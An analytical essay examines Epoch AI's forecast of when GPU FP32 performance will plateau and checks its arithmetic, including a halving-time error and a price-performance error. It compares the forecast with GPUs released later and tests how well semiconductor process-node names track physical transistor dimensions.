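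lower end: 0.5 + e^(−1.645 × 0.5) = 0.94 nm

upper end: 0.5 + e^(1.645 × 0.5) = 2.78 nm

About 3 per cent of the limits are above 3 nm, and fewer than one in a thousand are below 0.7 nm. On the central trend line, process size reaches the upper end of the 90 per cent range in 2029 and the lower end in 2036. It reaches the median limit about five years before it reaches 0.7 nm, so summarising the forecast as "0.7 nm by the early 2030s" wrongly pairs 0.7 nm with the date for the median limit.

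### A limit on cores

After transistors stop shrinking, designers can still add cores by using fewer transistors for each. Epoch AI assumed that this has a limit too. The GPUs in its dataset had between 600,000 and 40 million transistors per core. Those used in large machine-learning experiments had between about 2.5 million (Epoch AI gives both 2.4 and 2.6 million) and 12 million.

Hobbhahn and Besiroglu expected the limit on transistors per core to lie somewhat above the historical minimum and below the minimum for machine-learning GPUs. They used another log-normal distribution, with a mu of 0.3 and a sigma of 0.5. If the unit is millions of transistors, which fits their description, the median is 1.35 million and the 90 per cent range is 0.6 to 3.1 million.

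### A thousand simulated paths

The main forecast is for top GPUs, so Epoch AI replaced ordinary regression with quantile regression, which fits a line with a chosen share of the data below it. It used the 5th percentile for process size, since the best GPUs have the smallest process sizes, and fitted the 80th, 85th, 90th and 95th percentiles for cores. The four lines for cores had different slopes, and Epoch AI saw no strong reason to prefer one, so it picked one at random for each simulated path.

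Epoch AI also sampled a limit on process size and a limit on transistors per core for each path. Speed first grows along both trends. When process size reaches its limit, growth continues more slowly through added cores. When transistors per core also reach their limit, growth stops. Epoch AI repeated this 1,000 times for top GPUs and also ran the model for the median GPU.

| | Top GPUs | Median GPU |
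|---|---|---|
| Median date of the size limit | 2030 | 2034 |
| Median date of the core limit | 2033 | 2039 |
| Years in which the plateau begins | 2027–2035 | 2032–2044 |
| FP32 FLOP/s at the plateau | 10^14 to 10^15 | 3 × 10^14 to 5 × 10^15 |

The central trend line reaches 1.5 nm in 2033, which agrees with the median GPU's date of 2034, allowing for rounding. Top GPUs reach that size about four years earlier because they use newer nodes.

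In the forecast, the median GPU ends up faster than the top one, which Epoch AI called counterintuitive. It suspected that the cause was the slopes, with the median GPU's speed doubling every 2.34 years and the top GPU's every 2.69. It trusted the forecast for top GPUs more and considered the median forecast an overestimate. The slope for top GPUs is also uncertain. Epoch AI's earlier study estimated it from only 57 chips, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 2.40 to 3.30 years.

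Hobbhahn and Besiroglu also fitted planar transistors and FinFETs separately. Process size had fallen faster among FinFET GPUs, so this version of the forecast reached the limits earlier. They treated it as mild evidence at most because they had few FinFET chips. The short record is also a problem. In the simplified history of leading GPUs above, the years from 2016 to 2021 contain only two process sizes, 16 and 7 nm. A line fitted to those years has a halving time of 3.3 years, which mostly reflects the single step between the two sizes.

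### The missing conversion

Deriving the model's core limit from its size limit requires knowing how many transistors fit on a chip at that size. Epoch AI's report does not explain how it calculates this number. It says only that future GPUs will be roughly as large as today's.

Epoch AI probably didn't use the obvious method, which is to keep the chip's area fixed and let each transistor's area shrink with the square of the process size. That method gives a result about three times the upper end of the published range for top GPUs. Nvidia's A100, a 7 nm GPU from 2020, has 54.2 billion transistors, according to Epoch AI's hardware database. Shrinking from 7 to 1.5 nm would raise that to about 1.2 trillion. At 1.35 million transistors per core, the chip would have roughly 870,000 cores and, by the performance equation, would reach 2.9 × 10^15 FLOP/s.

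The odd result for the median GPU suggests that the size limit alone doesn't determine the number of transistors in the model. If it did, both versions of the forecast would have about the same plateau. The model may instead extend the historical growth in transistor count, a doubling every 2.68 years, until process size reaches its limit. The median GPU would then get four more years of growth than the top GPU, which means 2.8 times as many transistors and about 2.6 times the speed. The published plateaus differ by a factor of three to five, which roughly fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

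The plateau for top GPUs also implies surprisingly few transistors. The midpoint of the range on a logarithmic scale is 3.2 × 10^14 FLOP/s. According to the performance equation, a 1.5 nm GPU would need about 80,000 cores to reach that speed. At 1.35 million transistors per core, that is 108 billion transistors. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) notes that Nvidia's H100 already had 80 billion in 2022.

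With either method, an error in the size limit affects both when speed plateaus and how high the plateau is. If the true limit on process size were half of what a forecaster assumed, shrinking would last 4.8 years longer. The final speed would be about 4.1 times as high if transistor count follows its trend over time, and 4.7 times as high if it follows the square of the process size.

### Assumptions and two errors

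Epoch AI listed several reasons why the forecast could be wrong. Shrinking might slow down before it reaches any physical limit, for example because research budgets can't keep growing exponentially. The model has no separate limit for heat, and it leaves out 3D chip designs and other kinds of computing, such as quantum computers. Once shrinking ends, designers might find ways to build cores with fewer transistors than ever before, which would raise the plateau. The estimate also depends on GPUs being able to use far more cores in parallel without losing performance.

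Hobbhahn and Besiroglu also warned against reading the coefficients as causal, because process size and the number of cores are strongly correlated. This matters for a forecast in which one stops changing while the other keeps changing. The data contain no long period in which that happened across the whole market, so they provide little evidence of how GPUs would behave if it did.

One of Epoch AI's supporting arguments depends on an incorrect halving time. Chips have grown larger over time, and Epoch AI argued that the model already accounts for this through the number of cores. Cores doubled every 2.70 years, while Epoch AI calculated that the square of the process size halved every 3.23 years. Cores would then have multiplied faster than transistors shrank, which would explain the larger chips. But the process size halved every 4.76 years, so its square halved every 2.38 years. That is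 faster than the number of cores doubled, so the argument fails.

Epoch AI's second argument that larger chips would not change much relied on Pollack's rule, a rule of thumb that processor performance grows with the square root of area. Under this rule, even a tenfold increase in area would raise performance only about 3.2 times. That still seems significant next to a published range that spans a factor of ten.

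The report's figure for price-performance is also wrong. It puts the plateau at 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP per dollar, assuming constant prices and three years of use. A GPU with 10^14 to 10^15 FLOP/s does about that many operations in total over three years (about 9.5 × 10^7 seconds), so the figure would be right only if the GPU cost one dollar. At a price of $1,000, the GPU would deliver 10^19 to 10^20 FLOP per dollar. The best GPU in Epoch AI's 2023 study delivered about 4.2 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar in FP32 over two years of use. Using the 2022 figure to forecast AI training costs would make computing look about a thousand times too cheap.

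### GPUs released since the forecast

The predicted plateau begins in 2027 at the earliest, so it's too soon to test the dates, but the trends leading up to it can be compared with newer GPUs.

Epoch AI did not publish the coefficients of its line for top GPUs. If that line falls as fast as the central one and reaches 1.5 nm in 2030, it passes through about 4.5 nm in mid-2022 and 2.9 nm in mid-2025. Nvidia's H100 of 2022 was on this line, with a process size of 4 or 5 nm depending on how one reads "4N". The B200 of 2024 and the B300 of 2025 stayed on 4NP, a process in the same family as 4N, which left Nvidia about two years behind the line by 2025. AMD kept up with the line in 2025 with the MI355X, whose compute chips have a process size of 3 nm.

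Nvidia's pause resembles the earlier plateau at 28 nm and is not much evidence that shrinking is ending, since newer nodes were available. Manufacturers have already passed some of the simulated limits. About 21 per cent of the limits from Epoch AI's distribution are above 2 nm, and TSMC and Samsung now make "2 nm" chips. About 30 per cent are above 1.8 nm, the process size of Intel's 18A. A forecaster who takes process sizes literally would have to discard those limits and make the expected date later, while one who looks at gate lengths would learn almost nothing about the limit from the same chips.

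FP32 speed has roughly followed the forecast too. The L40's 9 × 10^13 FLOP/s was only 10 per cent below the bottom of the plateau range, less than a year after the data ended. AMD rates its MI300X, released in late 2023, at about 1.6 × 10^14, which rules out a plateau at 10^14. If top speed had doubled every 2.69 years after the L40, it would have reached about 1.8 × 10^14 by mid-2025. AMD's MI355X is slightly slower than the MI300X, at just under 1.6 × 10^14.

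Estimates of the wider trend depend on which chips they include:

| Estimate | What it covers | FP32 doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's 2022 forecast | Top GPUs, 2006–2021 | 2.69 years |
| Epoch AI's 2023 study | 45 machine-learning accelerators, 2010–2023 | 2.3 years |
| Epoch AI, quoted by Del Sozzo and colleagues | Machine-learning hardware, 28 per cent growth a year | 2.8 years |
| Baily and colleagues, quoted by Del Sozzo and colleagues | Nvidia and AMD GPUs of all classes, 23 per cent growth a year | 3.3 years |
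| Del Sozzo and colleagues | 102 Nvidia datacentre GPUs, 2007–2025, tensor cores included | 1.67 years |

Rahman (2024), in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, reached the same figure as the 2023 study. The much faster growth in the last row isn't a failure of the forecast, because that row includes TF32, a format for tensor cores, which the forecast explicitly excluded. Del Sozzo and colleagues counted TF32 as FP32 because tensor cores and FP32 units compete for space on the chip, although TF32 stores numbers in 19 bits.

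However, the exclusion makes the forecast much less useful for AI. In 2022 the H100 could already do about 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s in 16-bit precision on its tensor cores, almost exactly the top of the range that Epoch AI predicted FP32 performance would reach a decade later. Epoch AI estimated in 2023 that moving from FP32 to lower precision had given the same speedup as three to nine years of ordinary progress. FP32 performance could therefore plateau because manufacturers use the space for tensor cores, in which case the plateau would not be evidence about transistors.

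### Later uses

Later authors have mostly reused the data and the two-feature fit rather than the limit dates. Epoch AI's 2023 study used the 1,948 GPUs as a comparison group for machine-learning hardware. Epoch AI's hardware database still has a process size column but defines process size as a "nominal" manufacturing scale.

Constantin's essay on the end of Moore's law cites the fit in a footnote as evidence that cores and process size explain 95 per cent of the variation in GPU speed. She bases her own date for the end of shrinking, about 2030, on other sources. These are a 2015 estimate that heat would make transistors switch at random once gates are 4 to 5 nm long, and Paolo Gargini's prediction that lithography, the printing of circuits with light, would reach its limits around 2029.

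Constantin knew that "3 nm" was a marketing term and put the real gate length at 16 to 18 nm, but that length makes her first argument hard to accept. To shrink from 17 nm in 2023 to 4.5 nm in 2030, gates would have to halve in length about every 3.7 years, which is faster than process size halves on Epoch AI's trend. In the 18 years before 2023, gate length had at most halved.

Besiroglu later worked with Ho and colleagues on an estimate that doesn't use process size. They estimated the least energy a chip could use per operation. They assumed that a 4-bit calculation needs between 30 and 3,000 transistor switches, each using at least 3 × 10^−20 to 10^−18 joules, and then added the energy lost in wires and through leakage. Their central estimate of the maximum efficiency is 4.7 × 10^15 operations per joule, about 200 times that of chips in 2023. If efficiency doubled every 2.7 years, the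 rate they cite for GPUs, chips would reach that maximum about 21 years after 2023, in the mid-2040s.

This is compatible with a plateau in the early 2030s, since a chip can become more efficient without gaining transistors. Efficiency also depends on quantities that have little to do with node names. Charging the wires is one of the main uses of energy, and their capacitance per centimetre hardly changes as chips shrink.

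## How closely process size tracks physical dimensions

In an appendix to Epoch AI's forecast, Hobbhahn and Besiroglu called process size a made-up term for something related to transistor size, and they admitted that real dimensions might have given more accurate predictions. They used process size anyway because it correlated very strongly with the smallest dimension of the transistor. They wrote that extrapolating either one gives very similar predictions.

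Hobbhahn and Besiroglu plotted process size against a transistor's smallest dimension, which seems to mean the lesser of gate length and fin width. A planar transistor has no fin, so its smallest dimension is the gate length. They found that the two quantities scaled very similarly, even when they distinguished planar transistors from FinFETs, but they don't give a correlation coefficient or a slope.

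They also gave two reasons for not switching to the smallest dimension. It isn't clearly the better measure, because a larger dimension can keep shrinking after the smallest has reached its limit. And their data included very few FinFET-based GPUs, so a trend fitted to those could be misleading.

Both reasons are fair, but they also make the plot weaker evidence. If the smallest dimension is a doubtful measure of transistor size, its agreement with process size does little to show that process size is a good stand-in. And if the data include few FinFETs, the plot provides the least evidence about the kind of transistor that the forecast extrapolates from.

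### Why falling series correlate

Two quantities that both fall steadily over time will correlate strongly even if they are unrelated. In the classic example, from 1926, the statistician Udny Yule compared the share of marriages held in the Church of England with the mortality rate from 1866 to 1911 (Ventosa-Santaulària, *Spurious Regression*, 2009). The correlation was about 0.95, because both had declined. For two unrelated series that each follow a straight line plus noise, r² approaches 1 as the series get longer.

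Wu, You and Zou (2016), in *On spurious regressions with trending variables*, measured how often this produces a false positive in a standard test. They simulated pairs of unrelated series with the same trend, 50 observations each, and tested every pair for a relationship at the 5 per cent level. At least 98 per cent of the pairs tested as related. When they added time to the regression as a variable and corrected for noise that carries over from one period to the next, the rate dropped to between 4 and 7 per cent.

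A more flexible measure of association doesn't necessarily help. Distance correlation can detect curved relationships as well as straight ones, but *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks* (2026) proves that the distance correlation between two independent random walks does not converge to zero as the walks get longer.

Process size and transistor dimensions are of course related, since a new node usually does shrink something. The trouble is that the correlation gives no information about how much. Suppose both follow exact log-linear trends:

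log10(process size) = a − b × year

log10(dimension) = c − d × year

Eliminating the year gives:

log10(dimension) = constant + (d / b) × log10(process size)

This is a straight line, so the correlation between the logarithms is exactly 1 for any positive *b* and *d*. It would still be 1 if the dimension shrank at a tenth of the rate of the process size.

The slope, *d* / *b*, reflects the difference in rates. It is the elasticity, or the percentage change in the dimension that goes with a 1 per cent change in process size. Noriega and Ventosa-Santaulària (2007), in *Spurious Regression and Trending Variables*, note that regressions between two straight-line trends are "not truly spurious" because the fitted slope converges to the ratio of the two trends, which is a real property of them.

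The dimension's halving time is the process size's halving time divided by the elasticity, so the two halve equally fast only when the elasticity is 1. At an elasticity of 0.5, a process size that halves every 4.76 years goes with a dimension that halves every 9.5 years. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu's claim that extrapolating either series gives similar predictions therefore holds only if the elasticity is near 1, which a strong correlation can't establish.

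Intel's gates show how far apart the two can be. WikiChip lists gate lengths of 35, 30, 26, 20 and 18 nm for Intel's 65, 32, 22, 14 and 10 nm nodes. The correlation between the logarithms of gate length and process size is 0.98, but the fitted elasticity is only 0.37. Process size fell to less than a sixth of its starting value while gate length roughly halved. (Including the doubtful 25 nm gate at the 45 nm node lowers the correlation to 0.90 and the elasticity to 0.32.)

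The naming convention is another reason to expect a high correlation. Manufacturers usually set each new name at about 70 per cent of the last, so process size is close to a count of generations, and anything that shrinks from one generation to the next will correlate with it. Gate length shrank much less regularly than the names did. Intel's gates became 46 per cent shorter between the 180 and 130 nm nodes, and 10 per cent shorter between 14 and 10 nm.

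### From gate length to fin width

The smallest dimension matches process size better than gate length does, but mostly because it stops being gate length partway through. WikiChip's figures for Intel, all in nanometres apart from the ratio, show where this happens:

| Process size | Gate length | Fin width | Smallest dimension | Smallest ÷ process size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 50 | n/a | 50 | 0.56 |
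| 65 | 35 | n/a | 35 | 0.54 |
| 32 | 30 | n/a | 30 | 0.94 |
| 22 | 26 | 8 | 8 | 0.36 |
| 14 | 20 | 8 | 8 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 18 | 7 | 7 | 0.70 |

From 90 to 10 nm, the process size fell by a factor of 9 and the smallest dimension by a factor of 7.1. The elasticity of the smallest dimension with respect to process size was therefore 0.89, which would look like a good match on a plot. Gate length fell by a factor of only 2.8, an elasticity of 0.46.

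Most of the difference comes from Intel's introduction of fins at 22 nm, when the smallest dimension dropped from 30 to 8 nm, although no part of the older transistor had shrunk by nearly that much. This change in which part was measured accounts for two thirds of the total fall on a logarithmic scale. The elasticity was 0.49 before the change, from 90 to 32 nm, and 0.17 after it, from 22 to 10 nm.

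The switch can't be repeated each generation, so it shouldn't be part of an extrapolated trend. The next change in transistor design doesn't seem to offer a similar drop, because the sheets in imec's experimental nanosheet transistor are 6.5 nm thick, about the same as the fins they would replace.

Intel's fin widths are also hard to reconcile with Hobbhahn and Besiroglu's finding that the match holds when FinFETs are treated separately. They went from 8 to 8 to 7 nm while the process size more than halved. WikiChip's page on the 7 nm node also lists a fin width of 6 nm, unchanged from the 10 nm node. Epoch AI had few FinFET data points, which may have looked consistent with almost any slope.

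Fin width is a rather imprecise measure. *A 22nm High Performance and Low-Power CMOS Technology*, by Auth, Allen and colleagues at Intel, gives a width of 8 nm for the 22 nm node. Chipworks, a firm that took chips apart to analyse them, examined one of Intel's 22 nm processors and found fins that taper from 15 nm at the bottom to 5 nm at the top (James, 2015, *Leading Edge Silicon Devices*). This 10 nm difference within one fin is ten times the change in fin width that WikiChip reports over the next two nodes.

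### Elasticities before and after 2011

Intel's switch to FinFETs in 2011 is a convenient place to divide the record. With two nodes and one dimension, the calculation is:

elasticity = ln(old dimension / new dimension) / ln(old process size / new process size)

Between Intel's 22 nm node and 18A, gate pitch fell from 90 to 50 nm, a factor of 1.8, while process size fell from 22 to 1.8 nm, a factor of 12.2. The natural logarithms of these factors are 0.588 and 2.503, so the elasticity of gate pitch with respect to process size is 0.588 / 2.503 = 0.23.

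The same calculation for other dimensions and periods, using WikiChip's figures and the measured dimensions given earlier for newer nodes, produces these estimates:

| Nodes compared | Gate length | Gate pitch | Metal pitch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel 250 nm (1997) to 22 nm (2011) | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| Intel 90 nm (2003) to 22 nm (2011) | 0.46 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Intel 22 nm (2011) to 10 nm (2019) | 0.47 | 0.65 | 1.01 |
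| Intel 22 nm (2011) to 18A (2025) | at most 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| TSMC N7 to N3E | — | 0.20 | 0.65 |

For gate length, the better dividing line is 130 nm rather than 2011. The elasticity has averaged 0.84 since 1997, but it was 1.6 from 250 to 130 nm, when gates shrank faster than node names, and 0.56 from 130 to 22 nm, when they shrank more slowly. *Standard Node Trend* (Jones, 2017) describes the same change at about 130 nm.

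Epoch AI's GPU data begin in 2006, well after this turn. In the years that matter for the forecast, the elasticity of gate length with respect to process size was a little under a half, both before and after 2011. With process size halving every 4.76 years, gate length halves about every ten years.

The pitches tracked process size more closely at first. *A 32nm Logic Technology Featuring 2nd-Generation High-k + Metal-Gate Transistors* (Natarajan, Armstrong et al., 2008) reports that Intel's gate pitch fell from 320 nm at the 90 nm node to 112.5 nm at the 32 nm node. The elasticity over those nodes is 1.01, so anyone who used process size to extrapolate gate pitch in 2009 would have had the right slope. Metal pitch tracked process size for even longer, with an elasticity of about 1 from the 22 nm node to the 10 nm node.

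After that, Intel's pitches barely tracked its process names. From 10 nm to 18A, the elasticity was 0.04 for gate pitch and 0.07 for metal pitch. Renaming explains some of this, since the process that Intel first sold as 10 nm became Intel 7. But neither elasticity exceeds 0.2 when the comparison starts from 7 instead of 10, or when it uses other published pitches for that node.

TSMC's metal pitch has tracked process size more closely, with an elasticity of 0.65 between N7 and N3E. Samsung's "5 nm" process has the same gate pitches as its 7 nm process, according to WikiChip, so the elasticity of gate pitch for that step is zero.

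The industry's roadmap doesn't show physical dimensions returning to their old relationship with process size. *Ab-initio NEGF Perspective of Ultra-Scaled CMOS* (2020) reports that the roadmap's targets for the "1 nm" node in 2031 are a gate length of 12 nm and a gate pitch of 40 nm. Compared with about 16 and 48 nm at "3 nm", these targets imply an elasticity with respect to process size of 0.26 for gate length and 0.17 for gate pitch.

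All these estimates are rough, because each depends on only two nodes and sources disagree about some of the dimensions. For the 22 nm node, Auth and colleagues give a gate length of 30 nm for the fastest transistors and 34 nm for the low-leakage ones, while WikiChip lists 26 nm. Using 30 nm would raise the gate-length elasticity for 2011 to 2019 from 0.47 to 0.65, and the upper bound for 18A from 0.28 to 0.33. For the 90 nm node, WikiChip lists a gate pitch of 260 nm instead of 320 nm, which would lower the 0.90 in the table to 0.75. Intel's metal pitch at the 10 nm node is either 36 or 40 nm, and using 40 nm would lower the estimate from 1.01 to 0.88.

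Another weakness is that the long series all come from Intel, whereas TSMC made most of the GPUs. The foundries' gate lengths are harder to find. WikiChip lists 8 or 10 nm for Samsung's 7 and 5 nm processes, but this is probably a mistake or a measurement of something else. It is about half the gate length of Intel's comparable 10 nm process, and well below the 16 nm that SemiWiki gives as the practical minimum for a FinFET. If WikiChip's figures were right, Samsung's gates would have followed the process names much more closely than Intel's.

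### A check from transistor counts

Epoch AI's report offers another test of process size that doesn't need any measured dimensions. If process size tracked the length and width of a transistor, transistor density would grow as the inverse square of process size. The report has enough information to estimate how fast density actually grew.

The number of transistors per GPU doubled every 2.68 years, or 0.373 doublings a year. Average die area (the area of the chip) roughly doubled within a decade, which is 0.1 doublings a year. Transistor density is the first divided by the second, so its doublings are the difference:

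0.373 − 0.100 = 0.273 doublings a year, or one every 3.7 years

Squared process size halved much faster, every 2.38 years. (The 3.23 years printed in the report is the error described earlier, and does not follow from its 4.76 years for process size.)

Over the 15 years of data, doubling every 3.7 years multiplies density by about 17, while doubling every 2.38 years multiplies it by about 79. Inferring density from squared process size would therefore have overestimated the improvement by a factor of more than four.

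The comparison can also be expressed as an elasticity. Density doubled every 3.7 years while process size halved every 4.76 years, so density grew roughly as process size to the power of −1.3. If process size were a true length, the exponent would be −2. Average transistor spacing scales as the inverse square root of density, so its elasticity with respect to process size was about 0.65, which is within the range of the pitch estimates above.

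The inputs might not describe the same GPUs, because many product listings lack a transistor count or a die area. The doubling of die area is also a rough reading of a chart for the last decade, while the transistor trend may cover the full period. Still, the conclusion doesn't depend much on die area. If chips had not grown at all, density would have doubled every 2.68 years, still slower than the 2.38 years implied by squared process size. For density to keep up, the average die would have had to shrink by about 28 per cent in a decade, but Sun and colleagues found that the largest GPU dies were growing.

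Density can also lag for reasons unrelated to naming. A GPU contains memory and analogue circuits as well as logic, and designers sometimes spread circuits out to make them faster or easier to cool. So the transistor counts show that process size was a poor guide to the density of finished GPUs, but not how much of the gap came from the manufacturing process.

### The standard node

The best evidence in favour of process size comes from people who were trying to replace it. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced machines for printing chip patterns, wanted a node name that would mean the same thing for every manufacturer. McLellan (2017), in *The ASML Standard Node*, traces its method to a 2015 conference paper by six ASML employees. They plotted conventional node names against half the gate pitch multiplied by half the metal pitch, and obtained this formula:

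standard node = 0.14 × (half gate pitch × half metal pitch)^0.67

A standard cell's area is proportional to the product of the pitches as long as the number of wiring tracks stays the same, so the product can be used as a measure of area.

Scotten Jones, the president of IC Knowledge, which models the cost of chipmaking, then repeated the exercise with other data. ASML had used 51 data points from 130 to 3 nm, and Jones suspected that as many as 14 were projections. In *The 2017 Leading Edge Semiconductor Landscape* (Jones, 2016), he used full pitches and a set of mostly real processes from 12 companies, ranging from 130 to 7 nm:

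standard node = 0.0427 × (gate pitch × metal pitch)^0.6929

According to SemiWiki, the fit had an r² of 0.991 both before and after Jones corrected the data, and the corrected data covered 54 processes. Intel's 14 nm process has pitches of 70 and 52 nm. Their product is 3,640 square nanometres, for which the formula gives 12.5 nm and Jones's updated version gives 12.4 nm.

He later added the number of tracks to the calculation because manufacturers had begun to save area by making cells with fewer tracks. The table shows his results alongside earlier values from *The 2016 Leading Edge Semiconductor Landscape* (Jones, 2016), which use ASML's formula and include some estimated pitches. All values are in nanometres.

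| Process | ASML's formula | Jones's fit | Jones's fit with tracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel 14 nm | 13.4 | 12.4 | 12.1 |
| Intel 10 nm | 8.8 | 8.0 | 8.3 |
| Samsung 14 nm | 16.6 | — | — |
| Samsung 10 nm | 12.0 | 11.5 | 11.2 |
| TSMC 16 nm | 18.3 | — | — |
| TSMC 10 nm | 11.0 | 10.0 | 10.3 |
| TSMC 7 nm | 9.5 | — | 7.9 |

At 14 and 16 nm, Intel's process was denser than its name implied and the other two were less dense. Intel's 10 nm process was comparable to the foundries' 7 nm processes, and with tracks included, all four companies' versions were within 0.5 nm of one another. The names differed from the standard node by up to about 20 per cent, which is modest when the names in the fit range from 130 to 7 nm. Process size was therefore a fairly good index of logic cell area down to 7 nm, even though it no longer equalled any length on the chip.

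Jones's exponent is more informative than the r² of 0.991, because names and pitches both fall with each generation and would correlate strongly anyway. If area were proportional to the square of the name, the exponent would be 0.5. The exponent of 0.6929 means that the pitch product varies as the name to the power of 1 / 0.6929, or 1.44. Halving the name goes with a fall in the pitch product to 37 per cent of its previous value, compared with 25 per cent if the name were a true length. The power of 1.44 is close to the 1.3 from Epoch AI's transistor counts, although the two estimates use completely different data.

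Fewer tracks and other layout improvements can make up the difference. *DeepScaleTool* (2021) cites Intel data in which the area of a logic circuit shrank to 0.37 times its previous value at both 14 and 10 nm. Scaling with the square of process size would have given 0.40 and 0.51, so process size understated the gain in density for Intel's logic in those years. Over the two steps together, the circuit's area fell to 14 per cent of its original value while the product of WikiChip's pitches fell to 27 per cent, so on a logarithmic scale about a third of the improvement came from something other than tighter pitches.

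ASML and Jones fitted their standard-node formulas to the names themselves, so a standard node can show only whether one company's names are more aggressive than the average. If every company had exaggerated its progress by the same amount, the standard node would not show it. McLellan guessed that ASML chose its constants to match Intel's names, which were less aggressive than the foundries'.

Newer processes provide a better test because the formula was fixed before they existed. Jones's 2016 version gives 8.1 nm for Samsung's "5 nm" process, 6.8 nm for Intel 3, 5.5 nm for TSMC's N3E and 7.1 nm for Intel 18A. Intel 18A gets a slightly larger value than Intel 3 because the formula ignores its shorter cells, which make it denser. Even allowing for that, the sizes in process names have shrunk much faster than the pitches since 7 nm.

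Because of the same slowdown, pitches shrank less than Jones himself projected. In the talk that SemiWiki summarised, he expected a gate pitch of 45 nm and a metal pitch of 26 nm at "5 nm", then 37 and 20 nm at "3.5 nm". N3E has pitches of 48 and 23 nm. The product of these two pitches is within 6 per cent of what Jones projected for "5 nm" and about 50 per cent larger than what he projected for "3.5 nm".

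## Where process size works: predicting performance across known generations

An equation can predict a chip's performance from its process size even if nothing on the chip has that length, as long as process size changes in a regular way with the real dimensions. The fitted coefficients then account for the conversion between the two.

Suppose that a GPU's speed depends on its number of cores and on some physical dimension, such as the spacing between transistors:

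log10(FLOP/s) = A + B × log10(cores) − G × log10(dimension)

The forecaster has no measurements of the dimension, but it follows process size along a power law:

dimension = c × (process size)^b

Here *c* is a constant and *b* is the elasticity of the dimension with respect to process size. In logarithms, this is log10(dimension) = log10(c) + b × log10(process size). Substituting it into the first equation gives:

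log10(FLOP/s) = [A − G × log10(c)] + B × log10(cores) − (G × b) × log10(process size)

This equation has the same form as the one Epoch AI fitted to its GPUs. The constant *c* has become part of the intercept, and *b* part of the coefficient of process size. Each GPU's predicted speed is exactly the same as if the forecaster had measured the dimension. Multiplying every process size in the database by five would change only the intercept.

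However, the fit no longer shows how strongly speed depends on the dimension itself. Epoch AI's coefficient of 0.397 corresponds to G × b, and the predictions are the same for any G and b with that product. If the relevant dimension is the average spacing between transistors, the elasticity b is about 0.65 and G is 0.61. If it is gate length, b is about 0.46 and G is 0.86.

The equation also works only with reported process sizes, because it was fitted to them. For a "3 nm" chip with a 16 nm gate, entering 16 instead of 3 would roughly halve the predicted speed, even though 16 nm describes the transistor more accurately.

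### What process size adds to the core count

In Epoch AI's data, core count alone explains 93.6 per cent of the variance. Adding process size raises this to 95.0 per cent and cuts the unexplained variance by about a fifth. The published BIC values imply that the typical error (one standard deviation) falls from a factor of about 1.49 to about 1.42. Process size therefore improves predictions of an existing GPU's speed only slightly.

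The improvement is small but unlikely to be due to chance. The coefficient has a standard error of 0.018 and a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.36 to 0.43, so halving the process size at a fixed number of cores is associated with 1.29 to 1.35 times the FLOP/s.

The 1.3 figure is harder to interpret because core count and process size are correlated (−0.64). GPUs made on finer nodes usually have more cores, partly because smaller transistors leave room for them. The published fit statistics imply that, in a fit using process size alone, halving process size goes with roughly 3.6 times the FLOP/s. The effect of shrinking transistors could be quite different from both figures. The 3.6 figure includes everything else that improved as process size fell, such as bigger chips, while 1.3 leaves out any cores that designers could add only because transistors had shrunk.

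The regression can still separate the two inputs despite their correlation of −0.64, which makes the standard error only about 30 per cent larger than if they were uncorrelated. The bigger problem is that process size partly stands in for clock speed, as the fits that include clock speed already suggested.

Epoch AI considered clock speed less important because it had risen little or not at all for many years. But Sun and colleagues found a large jump in 2016, when Nvidia moved from 28 to 16 nm and its clock speeds rose 43 per cent, from 1,216 MHz on the GTX 980 to 1,733 MHz on the GTX 1080. For the same step in process size, Epoch AI's equation gives a performance gain of only 25 per cent at a fixed number of cores, which is less than the faster clocks alone would provide.

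This doesn't matter for prediction as long as clock speed and process size keep changing together. If a manufacturer used a smaller process size to save power at the same clock speed, the equation would overestimate its GPU's performance.

Because the coefficient is small, inconsistent process names have little effect on the equation's predictions. Entering 4 instead of 5 for Nvidia's "4N" process raises the predicted speed by only 9 per cent, although the same change corresponds to 1.5 years on the trend in process size.

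### Converting a design from one node to another

Chip designers often need to compare circuits made on different nodes. The textbook method treats process size as a length, so area shrinks with its square and delay in direct proportion. *DeepScaleTool*, a spreadsheet by Satyabrata Sarangi and Bevan Baas, replaces these rules with factors fitted to real chips. Sarangi and Baas read data points off Intel's published charts, fitted second-order polynomials to them, and produced separate factors for area, delay and energy at eleven process sizes from 130 to 7 nm.

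For a move from 130 to 45 nm, the tool divides area by 8.3, almost exactly the square of 130/45. It divides delay by 2.42, somewhat less than the 2.89 given by the textbook rule, and energy by only 4, compared with 24 under the same rule. Over this range, process size was a good guide to area but a very poor guide to energy, unless the user had a separate conversion for each quantity.

Sarangi and Baas tested the tool on TSMC's move from 10 to 7 nm, alongside an earlier academic method based on simulations and roadmap data:

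| Reduction from 10 to 7 nm | TSMC's data | *DeepScaleTool* | Earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | 30–35% | 36.7% | 59% |
| Delay | 10% | 7.5% | 19.1% |
| Power | 35% | 30% | 9.1% |

The tool's stated errors of 1.7, 2.5 and 5 per cent are differences in percentage points, with the area error measured from the top of TSMC's range. Even so, the tool was much more accurate than the earlier method, and more accurate than squaring the process sizes, which gives a 51 per cent reduction in area.

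The methods diverge over many generations. From 130 to 7 nm, the tool divides area by about 755 and the earlier method by 110, while the usual halving per generation gives about 300. The Intel data stopped at 10 nm, so the tool's 7 nm factors are extrapolations. The tool's accuracy over one step doesn't show that the factor of 755 is right.

Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019), in *The Accelerator Wall*, needed to estimate how many transistors a chip has when its maker doesn't disclose the number. They fitted a formula to data sheets for 1,612 CPUs and 1,001 GPUs:

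transistors = 4.99 × 10^9 × (area / process size²)^0.877

Area is in square millimetres and process size in nanometres. If process size were a true length and all designs were equally dense, the exponent would be 1. Fuchs and Wentzlaff attributed the lower value to the difficulty of making full use of a large chip. Reported process sizes that shrank faster than the transistors could also explain it, and a single exponent for both area and process size can't distinguish the two explanations.

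For power, they sorted chips into groups of neighbouring nodes, such as 22 to 12 nm, and fitted a separate curve to each group instead of using a formula based on process size. The method uses process size only to identify a generation, so it requires no assumption about how process sizes relate to physical lengths.

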